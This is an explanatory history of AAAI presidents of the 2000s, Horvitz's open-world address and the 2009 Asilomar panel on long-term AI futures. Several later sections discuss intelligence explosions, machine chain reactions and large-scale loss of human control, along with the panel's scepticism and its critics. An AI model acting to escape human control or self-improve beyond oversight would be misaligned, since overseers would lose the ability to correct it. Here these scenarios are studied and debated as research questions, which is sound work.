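# AAAI's presidents of the 2000s, Eric Horvitz's presidency and the One Hundred Year Study on AI

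## AAAI, its presidents around 2000 to 2010, and the change of name in 2007

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society of AI researchers. It began in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name on 1 March 2007. Seven people held its presidency between 1999 and 2012. One of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which led in 2014 to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University.

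The University of Rochester (2009) called AAAI the world's largest professional society for AI researchers, though it put the membership at only 3,200. AAAI is a nonprofit corporation under California law, and its stated purpose is to promote AI research and the responsible use of AI. Its bylaws bar it from backing political candidates and from making lobbying a substantial part of its work, so any influence it has comes mostly through meetings and publications.

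AAAI's largest meeting is its annual conference, where researchers from every branch of AI present papers. For the 2007 conference in Vancouver, AAAI (2007) reported 923 submissions to the main technical programme, of which reviewers accepted 251. A sister conference on working applications ran alongside it, as did contests for mobile robots and poker programs. AAAI also holds smaller symposia in spring and autumn; in autumn 2007, each had room for forty to sixty people. It has published *AI Magazine* since 1980, and each year it elects a few fellows (seven in 2007) for sustained contributions over a decade or more.

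### How a president reaches office

Under AAAI's current bylaws, members elect a president-elect, who serves for two years, then automatically becomes president for two years and past president for two more. Student members cannot vote. A Nominating Committee puts forward the candidates, and it is allowed to put forward just one.

The president is the society's principal executive officer and presides over its governing board, the Executive Council, which consists of twelve elected councillors, the officers and the chairs of the main committees. A smaller Executive Committee, made up of the president, president-elect, past president and secretary-treasurer, handles daily business. The president may, with that committee's consent, set up a body to study an issue and make recommendations. Horvitz's panel of 2008 and 2009 was a body of this general kind. The past president chairs the long-range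 planning board and the committees that nominate candidates and choose fellows.

AAAI says the three stages are meant to provide continuity and support. The posts overlap. In 2003, for example, Tom Mitchell was president, Bruce Buchanan had just finished his term and Ron Brachman was about to begin his. AAAI has used two-year terms since 1985, and lists the presidents of this period as follows.

| President | Term | Main field of research |
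|---|---|---|
| Bruce Buchanan | 1999–2001 | Expert systems |
| Tom Mitchell | 2001–2003 | Machine learning |
| Ron Brachman | 2003–2005 | Knowledge representation |
| Alan Mackworth | 2005–2007 | Constraint satisfaction, robotics |
| Eric Horvitz | 2007–2009 | Reasoning and decisions under uncertainty |
| Martha Pollack | 2009–2010 | Planning, assistive technology |
| Henry Kautz | 2010–2012 | Planning, assistive technology |

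Each president is invited to give a presidential address, usually at the annual conference. Buchanan had helped to build some of the first expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. In his 2000 address, he argued that programs would become more creative once they could examine and change their own criteria. Mitchell, of Carnegie Mellon University, used his 2002 address to connect AI with new methods of brain imaging. He later set out to build a program that reads facts from the web and gets better at it every day. Horvitz spoke in 2008 about AI in the open world.

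Pollack and Kautz had both turned from automated planning to technology for elderly or disabled people. In *Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution*, the published form of his own address, Mackworth (2009) called them pioneers of that work. Pollack had studied how AI could help elderly people with cognitive impairments, and Kautz had worked on an aid to guide people with such impairments through buildings.

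Pollack's term is the shortest in the table because she resigned in March 2010, eight months after taking office and before that year's conference (Pollack and Kautz 2010, *AAAI Leadership Transition*). Kautz, then president-elect, took over her duties until the annual business meeting, where he began his own full term a year early. That would have left the post of past president empty for Kautz's last year, so Horvitz agreed to stay in it for an extra year. He therefore served seven years as an officer, from 2005 to 2012, instead of the usual six.

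### Brachman's case for reuniting the field

Brachman gave his address at the 2005 conference. He was known for his work in knowledge representation, the study of how a program can store facts in a form it can reason with. He had also directed research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. There he promoted a programme to build computers that could reason, learn and handle unfamiliar situations. In *Systems That Know What They're Doing*, Brachman wrote that if the machines then in use were people, "we would say that they were totally clueless."

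Brachman's subject in 2005 was the break-up of AI into specialties. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, began with the common complaint that AI had been one field twenty-five years earlier, with the shared aim of building intelligent machines, but had become a loose set of areas whose members seldom spoke to one another. If so, a general society and a general conference had less to offer than before. Brachman thought the damage went much further, because he believed intelligence comes from many coupled components that produce intelligent behaviour only when they work together. A speech recogniser is not intelligent by itself, and neither is a route planner. A field with a separate community for each component can improve every one of them and still have nobody studying how they interact, which is where the intelligence would be found if Brachman was right.

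He therefore wanted researchers to treat systems integration and architecture (the plan by which the parts of a system fit together) as scientific problems. He looked to large projects and "grand challenges" to force this integration, and concluded that AAAI was more essential than ever because the specialties could still meet there. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, also found the field fragmented and traced how it got that way. In that account, extravagant predictions had failed, researchers had repeatedly blamed the wrong tools or the wrong forms of representation, and each new fashion had left behind another faction ignorant of the rest.

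One objection to Brachman is that components have to work before anyone can usefully combine them. DARPA's record gives some support to both sides. According to *Integrated AI Systems*, a later *AI Magazine* article, the agency tried large integrated projects in the 1980s, including an autonomous land vehicle and an assistant for pilots. They did not succeed, and decades of work in separate specialties followed. In the 2000s DARPA tried again with its Grand Challenges, races for driverless vehicles, and this time the cars were able to drive themselves. Mackworth credited Brachman with stimulating those contests from inside DARPA. The components had improved by then, which supports the objection, but producing a working car still took a task that needed all of them at once.

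The response within AAAI was modest. The 2007 conference had a special track for "integrated intelligence", meaning work that combined abilities from distinct areas of AI. The track received 46 papers and accepted 13, compared with 923 submissions to the main programme.

### The change of name

Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia succeeded Brachman, who had worried about the field's coherence. Mackworth later admitted that the question of the association's name was "a little tricky" for him to raise because he was a Canadian leading an American association, but American colleagues assured him that somebody should raise it.

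The case for changing the name rested on where the members and authors came from. Mackworth reported that about a third of the members were not American, and neither were about half of the people who submitted papers or came to the conferences. Submissions for 2007 came from a record 45 countries, with 61 percent from outside the United States. In an editorial at the front of AAAI's Spring 2007 issue of *AI Magazine*, he wrote that beyond the annual conferences in North America, the label "American" did not describe much of what the society did. The old name covered the society's national role but not its international one.

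The Executive Committee proposed "Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence". This name was attractive because it dropped "American" but kept the initials, and with them the logo and what Mackworth called the "brand". Researchers already knew both the society and its conference as AAAI.

The officers consulted many other AI societies, because dropping "American" from the name might look like an attempt to compete with them. Many of those societies favoured the change. The Executive Council voted for the proposal unanimously, with one abstention, and a planning committee of all the past presidents and the current presidential officers also supported it. The members then voted. Mackworth had expected "a bit of a firestorm" but met none, and he put support among the members at over 90 percent. The Council unanimously endorsed the result, and the new name took effect on 1 March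 2007.

The society's mission stayed the same when its name changed, and AAAI (2007) said in its press release that the scope and location of its activities would not change. That summer's conference took place in Canada, for only the second time, but Mackworth called this a coincidence.

### Mackworth's address: can anyone trust a robot?

Mackworth gave his presidential address at that conference, in his home town of Vancouver, in July 2007. He argued that constraint satisfaction is central to intelligent behaviour. In its classic form, a constraint satisfaction problem has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and rules about which combinations are allowed. In Sudoku, for example, the variables are the squares, the values are the digits from 1 to 9, and the rules require every row, column and three-by-three block to contain each digit once.

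In the address, Mackworth also used Sudoku to represent an old way of thinking about robots, which he called "good old-fashioned AI and robotics". In this picture, which he described as a deliberate cartoon, the robot is alone and performs one action at a time. Its actions never fail, and it has a perfect model of their effects. Its world is closed, meaning that its description of things is complete and whatever it does not know to be true is false. Such a robot can look at the world once, work out a plan, and carry out the steps in order without looking again. This works for toy blocks on black velvet, and in a factory where a single arm has the exact position of everything.

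It does not work for football, which was Mackworth's main example. A match involves 22 players and a referee, and chance matters. Each player sees only part of the field, and a robot can infer little about what is happening behind it. It must replan after almost every event. Although programs had famously beaten the world champion at chess, he considered the game closer to Sudoku, because it adds a second player but still provides perfect information. His laboratory had built what he called the world's first robot football players, two radio-controlled toy trucks named Zeno and Heraclitus that played under an overhead camera. By 2007 the international RoboCup tournament brought together about 1,700 people and 1,000 robots.

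Mackworth proposed dropping the old assumptions and keeping the constraints, but letting them change over time. For a robot about to kick a ball, the constraint is that the foot and the ball should be at the same position at some future moment. He counted the constraint as satisfied if the robot and its surroundings, treated as one moving system, settle into that condition, approach it ever more closely, or keep returning to it soon enough. In dynamical systems terms, the set of solutions has to be an attractor.

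The section of the address on trust, which has aged best, relied on this technical point. Mackworth said that robots as people then built them were neither trustworthy nor reliable. He agreed that the world needed robot ethics and robot law, but found much of the discussion naive, starting with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, under which a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Such a law is useless unless engineers can state it precisely and check whether a given machine will obey it, and they had no adequate way to do either. He asked for one language to describe the robot and its surroundings, another to specify how it should behave, and a method of checking the description against the specification. For real robots, he expected only guarantees that hold to within a small margin of error, not certainty.

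With Ying Zhang he had developed a framework of this sort, and he illustrated it with a robot that had to find, chase and kick a ball. The whole specification was four constraints in order of priority:

1. The ball is in the camera image.
2. The ball is in the centre of the image.
3. The robot's base points the same way as its camera.
4. The robot is at the ball.

Whenever a condition higher on the list no longer holds, the robot stops its current task and restores that condition first. If the ball rolls out of view during the chase, the robot goes back to looking for it. Software can turn the list into a controller automatically. The controller worked in simulation and on the real robot, and Mackworth and his colleagues could prove that, under certain conditions, the robot would always eventually kick the ball again. His answer to whether robots can do the right thing was yes, sometimes,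 "almost always, and we can prove it, sometimes."

The claim is careful and small, and Mackworth himself called the example almost trivial. A proof that the robot will eventually kick the ball does not cover what it might knock over on the way, unless somebody has included that as a constraint. The proof also holds only for the surroundings as the engineers have modelled them. Mackworth granted that nobody can model them fully, and he and other colleagues were working on a version that used probabilities. The larger difficulty is writing the specification, because "do not harm a human being" is harder to state exactly than "the ball is in the image". Still, Mackworth was right to ask for a way to say what a machine should do and to check beforehand that it will do it.

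He still sees the physical robot as the model of intelligence. The University of Toronto announced a January 2026 talk by him contrasting embodied agents, which act in the world through real bodies, with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which usually have no physical contact with the world.

Mackworth also said in 2007 that reporters first asked him whether he worried about robots "rising up and taking over", and whether robots would keep people as pets. He accepted that robots could become as smart as their makers, and said those makers had a heavy responsibility to think about how the machines would change society. But he treated the fear of a takeover as a kind of moral panic, without arguing whether it was sound, and responded by pointing to helpful robots such as an arm for brain surgery, a wheelchair that finds its own way, and cars that might reduce road deaths. He said legal liability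 was largely what held such machines back, since hardly any insurer would cover them.

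## Horvitz's 2008 presidential address on AI in the open world

Eric Horvitz followed Mackworth as president and gave his address in Chicago in July 2008, at the opening session of the annual conference. Mackworth had criticised the assumption that robots face a closed world, and Horvitz made a similar complaint about AI programs of every kind. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (2008), he argued that these programs still reasoned largely as if their descriptions of the world were complete, and that researchers should build systems that allow for gaps in their own knowledge.

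### A doctor and decision theorist

Horvitz has a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford. As a member of Stanford's Medical Computer Science Group, he wrote *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), which starts from a practical difficulty with decision theory. Under the theory, an ideal reasoner multiplies the value, or utility, of every possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. A complete analysis can require more computing power than anyone has, so Horvitz wanted to weigh the benefits of the reasoning itself against the resources it uses.

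The 1987 paper introduced what Horvitz calls bounded optimality. *Bounded optimality*, a page on his website, defines it as getting the highest expected utility from a reasoning system, given its hardware and the range of problems it will face. For instance, a chess program can't examine every line of play in five minutes, but some program would make the best use of that time on a given machine. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had earlier described "satisficing", in which a decision-maker settles for an option that is good enough. Horvitz distinguishes his goal from heuristic approaches like Simon's. The designer still looks for the best program, but only among those the machine can run.

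By 2008 Horvitz was a principal researcher and research area manager at Microsoft Research. AAAI noted in the conference programme that he had chaired the association for research on uncertainty in AI. Microsoft now lists him as its Chief Scientific Officer and founder and chair of Aether, its internal committee on AI and ethics.

### Closed and open worlds

If a railway timetable lists no train at 3.15, a passenger concludes that no train leaves then. This is closed-world reasoning, and it is sensible here because the railway means the timetable to be complete. But if penicillin is not on a list of a patient's allergies, the patient may still be allergic to it, because perhaps nobody asked.

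Logicians call this second attitude the open-world assumption, under which a statement can be true whether or not any particular observer knows it. Horvitz used the term more broadly, to cover systems that also allow for gaps in their concepts and inferences. The patient might have an allergy that nobody recorded, or a disease that the program cannot represent.

AI researchers already had a good way to handle missing knowledge. Early AI had relied heavily on logic, which made everyday actions hard to describe. Turning a car key starts the engine only if the battery has charge, the tank has fuel, nobody has blocked the exhaust, and so on without end. This is known as the qualification problem. Many researchers later turned to probability, and Horvitz described the approach on his slides as "push unknown & unrepresented details into probabilities".

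Horvitz illustrated this with a small network about starting a car, which has five variables: the fuel, the battery, the fuel gauge, whether the engine turns over and whether the car starts. The gauge runs on the battery, so if it reads empty and the engine doesn't turn over, the battery may be flat rather than the tank empty. The network accounts for everything it leaves out, such as a blocked exhaust, in a single number, the probability that a car with fuel and an engine that turns over still fails to start.

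With that figure the program can give sensible odds, but it cannot suggest looking at the exhaust, because the exhaust is not in the network. The figure is also wrong if the owner has since fitted an anti-theft device. Probability handles uncertainty about the five variables, but a person still has to choose them, and that choice again assumes a closed world.

Horvitz used the term "framing problem" for the question of how a program could work out for itself which goals, objects and relationships a decision involves. He showed one line of work in which a program draws on a large store of general rules to build a small probability model for each case, such as a patient named Tom with a blood pressure of 144/90. In another, by Brian Milch and colleagues, the model allows for objects that nobody has listed. Bounded optimality has the same difficulty, because a designer must describe a range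 of problems before finding the best program for it.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University took up the subject in his 2016 AAAI presidential address, and in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) he used Horvitz's talk as the starting point for a progress report. By then, research on the subject included both machine learning for safety-critical uses and anomaly detection, or spotting cases unlike anything a system has learned from.

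### Deciding when to stop thinking

A program whose knowledge is always incomplete also has to decide how long to reason. Horvitz's tool for this was the expected value of computation, which *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) had defined for programs that reason with probabilities. It is the expected benefit of further reasoning minus the loss from delay. Further reasoning helps only if it might change the decision, so the program has to estimate how its probabilities could change if it continued. The estimate can be rough, and the program can improve it with experience.

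To use invented numbers, suppose that ten more seconds of computing have a 30 percent chance of improving a decision by 20 points. The expected gain is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points.

- If delay costs 0.5 points a second, ten seconds cost 5 points. The net value is +1, so the program should continue.
- If delay costs 0.8 points a second, ten seconds cost 8 points. The net value is −2, so the program should act now.

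Horvitz applied the idea to emergency medicine. One of his graphs plotted upper and lower bounds on a probability against computing time, with the advice "Treat patient for respiratory failure now!" A program of this sort can recommend a treatment without computing the exact probability, because once every value between the bounds favours the same treatment, more computing would delay the choice but not change it.

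Working out the value of more computing also takes time, so Horvitz looked at how to divide a program's time between solving a problem and reasoning about how to solve it. That reasoning is worthwhile only if the program does better with it than without it. He also considered programs that face one problem after another, which can use idle time to prepare for future problems or accept a slightly worse answer now to do better later.

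### Examples from the desert to the telephone

Horvitz's example of a closed-world failure was Sandstorm, the driverless vehicle that Carnegie Mellon University entered in DARPA's 2004 desert race. Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come* reported that it covered 7.4 of the 142 miles, the best result in the race. Sandstorm then cut a hairpin bend too tightly, its left wheels slipped off the trail, and it got stuck on the bank of earth at the trail's edge. It spun its wheels for more than six minutes and melted the rubber off its front tyres before the crew stopped it by remote control. Horvitz showed a video of this under the heading "Where there's Smoke…" and called for machines with a model of anomaly and surprise.

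The engineers had prepared for some mishaps. Two minutes earlier, Sandstorm had hit a boulder and left the trail, and its recovery software had backed it up and got it moving again. On the berm, it kept trying to drive out long after this could help. The accident had ordinary causes, including discarded laser readings and position errors, and better engineering could have prevented it without any model of surprise. By the time Horvitz spoke, another Carnegie Mellon vehicle had won a 60-mile DARPA race on roads shared with other cars. The ability to recognise surprise would still help a machine deal with failures that engineers do not prevent.

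He also praised contests that put robots in unfamiliar places. In one, robots went on a scavenger hunt through rooms they had never seen, looking for items such as an electric iron, a marzipan chocolate bar and a DVD of *Shrek*.

Another example used a messier version of the blocks world, one of AI's oldest toy problems. In the usual version, a robot arm moves blocks that always stack neatly. In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2007, online 2011), Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling used a physics simulator where blocks vary in size, piles can topple and the gripper is unreliable. Their program learned probabilistic rules from examples of actions and their results. In one rule, a gripper picking up a small block that sits on another lifts both 80 percent of the time. In another, a block placed on a stack with a small block at the top lands on the stack 62 percent of the time,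 falls to the table 12 percent of the time, and brings the small block down with it 4 percent of the time. The other 22 percent is "noise", which covers outcomes the rule does not try to describe.

The noise category made a large difference. The researchers tested the rules by having a planner use them to stack blocks as high as it could. Doing nothing scored 9.2, a person directing the gripper scored 16.2, and the full program came close to the person. A version without the noise category had to explain every event, so it fitted its rules to accidents and did about as badly as doing nothing. The full program also worked out the concept of stack height for itself. A version that kept the noise category but had only the traditional vocabulary, which has no term for stack height, again did about as badly as doing nothing.

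This is the best evidence in the talk for Horvitz's position, because the program acted better once it allowed for events it could not explain. But Pasula and colleagues still assumed that the program had a complete and correct view of every block, an assumption they themselves called "ultimately indefensible".

ClearFlow, a traffic system from Horvitz's laboratory, was meant to fix a problem with simpler route-planning software. According to Microsoft Research's *Machine Learning and Intelligence for Sensing, Inferring, and Forecasting Traffic Flows*, such software took account of jams only on roads with sensors, mainly highways, so it often sent drivers onto side streets that were even more crowded. "It hit me that we had to do all the side streets," Horvitz said, in a remark that TechRadar repeated in *Microsoft's Clearflow aims to beat traffic* (2008).

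Over about four and a half years, Horvitz's team collected GPS data from volunteers, buses and other vehicles in the Seattle area, covering some 20,000 trips and 300,000 km. A program learned from the data how traffic flow on one road depends on the flow on others and on the road's own features, so it could estimate speeds on streets that nobody was measuring. In April 2008 Microsoft launched the service, ClearFlow, in 72 North American cities, updating speeds for about 60 million street segments every few minutes. ClearFlow handles missing measurements well, but people still decide in advance which roads it covers and that it should estimate speed. By Horvitz's broad definition, it is therefore only partly an open-world system.

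Horvitz wanted machines to determine when to involve a person in tasks they could not finish alone. VoiceDialer, Microsoft's internal telephone directory, recognised spoken names from a list of more than 20,000 and connected the calls. Horvitz and Paek (2007) studied about 60,000 logged calls in *Complementary computing*. The system recognised a name and put the call through in only 45 percent of them. In 25 percent, the caller asked for an operator, and in 13 percent, the caller hung up. VoiceDialer automatically transferred the rest to an operator, either after too many mistakes or when it determined that the name was not in the directory.

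Horvitz and Paek designed a policy that estimates, at each step, how much longer the caller will need if the machine carries on, allowing for the chance that the call will end up with an operator anyway. If the estimate is longer than the time needed to wait for an operator and get help, the system transfers the caller at once. For example, it would transfer a caller who probably needs another 40 seconds with the machine if an operator could finish the job within 25. When the operators are busy, it lets the machine keep trying for longer. This is much like calculating the expected value of computation, where further computation uses up the caller's time.

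VoiceDialer also showed how a closed world can go out of date. Its recognition worsened as employees left and new ones joined, because nobody regularly retuned the software for the new names. The new policy can adjust to this decline if it keeps learning from recent calls. Horvitz and Paek tested it in simulations based on real calls. The simplest version considers only time, but they also worked on one that accounts for callers' frustration.

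### The bricklayers and the panel

Horvitz closed by discussing the research community. His slides showed AI divided into about thirty specialties, many with their own conferences. Brachman had seen this fragmentation as a threat to the study of intelligence as a whole. Horvitz defended the specialties with a story Simon had told in 1947, in which somebody asks three bricklayers what they are doing. The first is laying bricks, the second is building a wall, and the third is "helping to build a great cathedral". On this view, a researcher working on a narrow problem can still be working on the larger one.

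The story does not answer Brachman's main objection, because cathedral builders work from a plan and AI researchers had no agreed plan for how their parts would fit together. Horvitz accepted some of this. Earlier in the talk he had called for "integrative intelligence" that would combine separately developed components. One of his examples was a computer receptionist that used a camera, speech recognition, dialogue planning and an animated figure, and tried to infer which of the people in front of it were in the same group.

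Before turning to the community, Horvitz spoke about the responsibilities of AI researchers. He listed social value and quality of life, then privacy, democracy and freedom, and finally the long-term future of AI. He announced the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures to address this last subject. The panel would consider concerns about long-term outcomes and, "if warranted", possible guidance for research and policies that might "constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems. The wording left open whether there was any danger. A year earlier, Mackworth had answered fears of a robot takeover by pointing to helpful robots, whereas Horvitz asked colleagues to examine such fears.

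Long-term risk took up very little of the address. It appears on two of well over a hundred slides, although many of those only add a detail to the previous slide. Horvitz's abstract for the talk does not mention the panel.

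## The 2008–2009 panel on long-term AI futures

The panel Horvitz announced in Chicago had 25 members, including himself, and he chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report issued in August 2009. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. It wanted more research on nearer-term problems, such as privacy and malicious software, and on ways to check how complex systems will behave.

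### Why Horvitz convened it, and who took part

Most of the warnings and promises about superintelligent machines came from outside AI research. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI cited the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion", and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had written that unstoppable machine intelligence would inevitably bring about a "singularity". AAAI also mentioned films about machines that escape control. It argued that such anxiety among the public and scientists made it worthwhile for researchers to think harder, as a community, about where AI was going.

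Under its terms, the panel was to consider what successes AI might have and when, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It was to respond to fears about loss of human control and look at social, economic, legal and ethical effects. It was also to suggest what people could usefully do in advance, and to consider the research guidelines and policies that Horvitz had mentioned in Chicago. Its report would cover "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety.

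| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Co-chairs | Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman |
| Subgroup chairs | David McAllester (pace, concerns, control and guidelines); Milind Tambe (potentially disruptive advances); David Waltz (ethical and legal challenges) |
| Other members at the Asilomar meeting | Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso, Michael Wellman |
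| Members not listed as attending | Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Peter Stone |

The members worked in three subgroups for several months by email and telephone. Nineteen of them then met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

### Intelligence explosion and loss of control

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the fact that designing computers takes intelligence. If people build a computer that is better at this than they are, it can design a better computer than they could. That computer can design a better one still, and so on.

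Whether the process runs away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. For example, suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability.

- If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. They never total more than 20 points.
- If each later redesign adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on. The total grows until something else, such as a shortage of chips or energy, stops it.

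Speed also matters, because people could respond to a process in which each round takes five years, but perhaps not to one in which each takes a week. Horvitz and Selman described an intelligence explosion simply as computers designing computers "more intelligent than themselves", which fits all these cases. Some panelists therefore wanted researchers to define the term better and distinguish classes of accelerating intelligence, so that they could study how likely and how dangerous each was.

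Loss of control is separate from machine self-improvement, since either could happen without the other. The panel was sceptical of both, but its scepticism about loss of control applied only to large-scale loss.

The interim report gives few reasons for this. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and that researchers often found the pace disappointing. They also complained that the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked ordinary applications. Slow progress is a fair reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion was close in 2009, but a weaker reason to doubt that one would come later, because the argument for an explosion is that the pace would change.

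Dietterich gave another reason for doubt in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a survey of experts. He could imagine machines that drew on all the world's information to advise people, but he did not see who would have an incentive to build machines with broad powers to act. He expected people to give such systems "extremely limited permission" to act on their own. If he was right, a very intelligent machine would have little opportunity to take control.

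McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, was one of the panel's dissenters. In *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) reported a conversation in which McAllester predicted two milestones. The first was that people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself and then repeats the process. McAllester would not name a date, but he thought computers might out-think people within a couple of decades and certainly would eventually.

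Fortnow disagreed and expected no singularity, because he believed that no machine could match human self-awareness and reasoning. This does not fully answer McAllester's point, because a chain reaction requires machines that are good at designing machines, and they might do that without being self-aware.

Despite its scepticism, the panel agreed that more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable. Mackworth had made a similar request in his 2007 address, asking for a way to check a robot against a specification of what it should do. The subgroup also reviewed work on rules for autonomous systems, which the chairs compared to Asimov's laws, but the interim report proposes no such rules.

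### Nearer problems

The subgroup on shorter-term challenges looked for "rough edges" where AI was already affecting society. One was privacy, because companies were using AI and personal data to personalise their services. The panel wanted more work on methods that would personalise a service while protecting its users' privacy.

The panel was also concerned with how people and machines share a task. Horvitz had worked on this with the telephone directory that decides when to pass a caller to an operator. The panel wanted smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty. Explanation matters most at the handover, because the person taking over needs to know what the machine was trying to do and where it was unsure.

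The subgroup's most specific warning was that criminals and hostile governments might use advances in AI. Its members knew of no case of this, but they could imagine viruses and worms that would learn about a person or an organisation over a long period and then do costly damage in secret. They recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection without waiting for evidence of such attacks.

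Waltz's subgroup considered machines that make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or targeting a weapon. It asked who would be liable when such a system causes harm that nobody foresaw, and whether existing law was adequate. It also discussed machines that appear to care for people but have no feelings. The panel wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to join this research.

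The interim report has two large gaps relative to the terms of reference. AAAI had asked about the timing of AI successes and about socioeconomic effects, but the report does not forecast when any successes will occur, and it does not mention unemployment.

### The comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, said they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a "fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. That meeting became a model of scientists taking responsibility for the risks of their work. The chairs hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the 1975 one, for both scientists and the public.

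The chairs thought the comparison went no further. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their research, shortly after learning to modify genetic material, and needed to act urgently. The chairs saw no similar emergency in AI.

Selman gave two more differences in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later. The biologists' experiments posed immediate risks to the researchers and the population. Physical containment could reduce those risks substantially, and scientists could ban particular experiments. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones. But it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or autonomous control, which driverless cars also need.

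These differences help explain why the 2009 meeting had such modest results. The biologists had to decide whether and under what conditions to resume their experiments, while the AI researchers faced no comparable decision and so recommended further study.

### Publicity, and a final report that never came

The panel presented its work at the 2009 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena before it published anything. According to the programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (IJCAI, 2009), Horvitz and Selman moderated a one-hour session on 15 July, and Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz spoke about the panel's discussions.

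Ten days later, The New York Times ran John Markoff's article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* on the front page of its Sunday paper. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper that scientists should engage the public early, before the two sides became as entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. Fortnow thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". AAAI's web page about the study, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, also lists a *New Scientist* article of 27 July, *Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?* Both headlines emphasised danger, which the panel had hoped to play down.

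The panel almost certainly never issued a final report. In their interim report of August 2009, the chairs wrote that it had not yet done so. The book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report in 2012 under the same title, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with that sentence unchanged, though a reprint may simply keep old wording. AAAI's own page on the panel, still online in 2026, is stronger evidence because it has only the interim report and the slides from Pasadena.

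The subgroup on control suggested outreach to the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", including why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report does not give those reasons beyond its remarks on the pace of progress. A final report would have been the natural place for them, and without one, outsiders had to take the panel's judgement largely on authority.

### Objections from 2009 to 2012

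Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen questioned the choice of members in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), noting that nobody from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act morally, had been at Asilomar. They had an interest in the matter, having just published a book on the subject, but they were right about the omission. The panel partly conceded the point when it called for ethicists and legal scholars to be brought in.

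A related problem is that the panelists were AI researchers judging warnings about their own field. They knew better than anyone how little their programs could do, but they also had reasons to prefer a comforting answer, since public alarm might threaten their funding or their freedom to work. This conflict of interest does not show that they were wrong, but it made it more important for them to publish their argument.

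Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected to the reassurance itself. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. He was willing to accept that people might keep control of them, but asked which people would. Machines that obey their owners could still cause mass unemployment, invade privacy, destabilise financial markets and give dictators unbeatable robot armies. He also feared a permanent class system, in which the wealthy buy greater intelligence and use it to become wealthier. The panel had covered privacy and hostile governments, but said little about how AI would distribute power and money.

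The 2012 reprint included two invited comments. In one, the AI researcher Itamar Arel read the report as a product of the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that a breakthrough might come fairly soon. He thought researchers should assume that human-level machines were possible and ask how long people would be able to control them, and how to keep them from hostile groups. He wrote that simply dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". One promising line of work he mentioned was "deep machine learning", which processes information in layers, somewhat as the brain's cortex does.

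Vinge, whose writing had helped to prompt the study, was friendlier. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and considered this and continued discussion the most important steps towards a good outcome. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because he thought more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

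### How opinion changed by 2015

Selman recalled in his slides that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings from outside were alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years later because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman thought the main cause was that machine perception had started to work. For decades, researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that something else would describe the scene. Even Stanley, the driverless car that Thrun's team entered in DARPA's 2005 race, "drove around 'blind'" in Selman's view. Once programs could recognise what was in front of them, researchers could apply those older methods to the real world.

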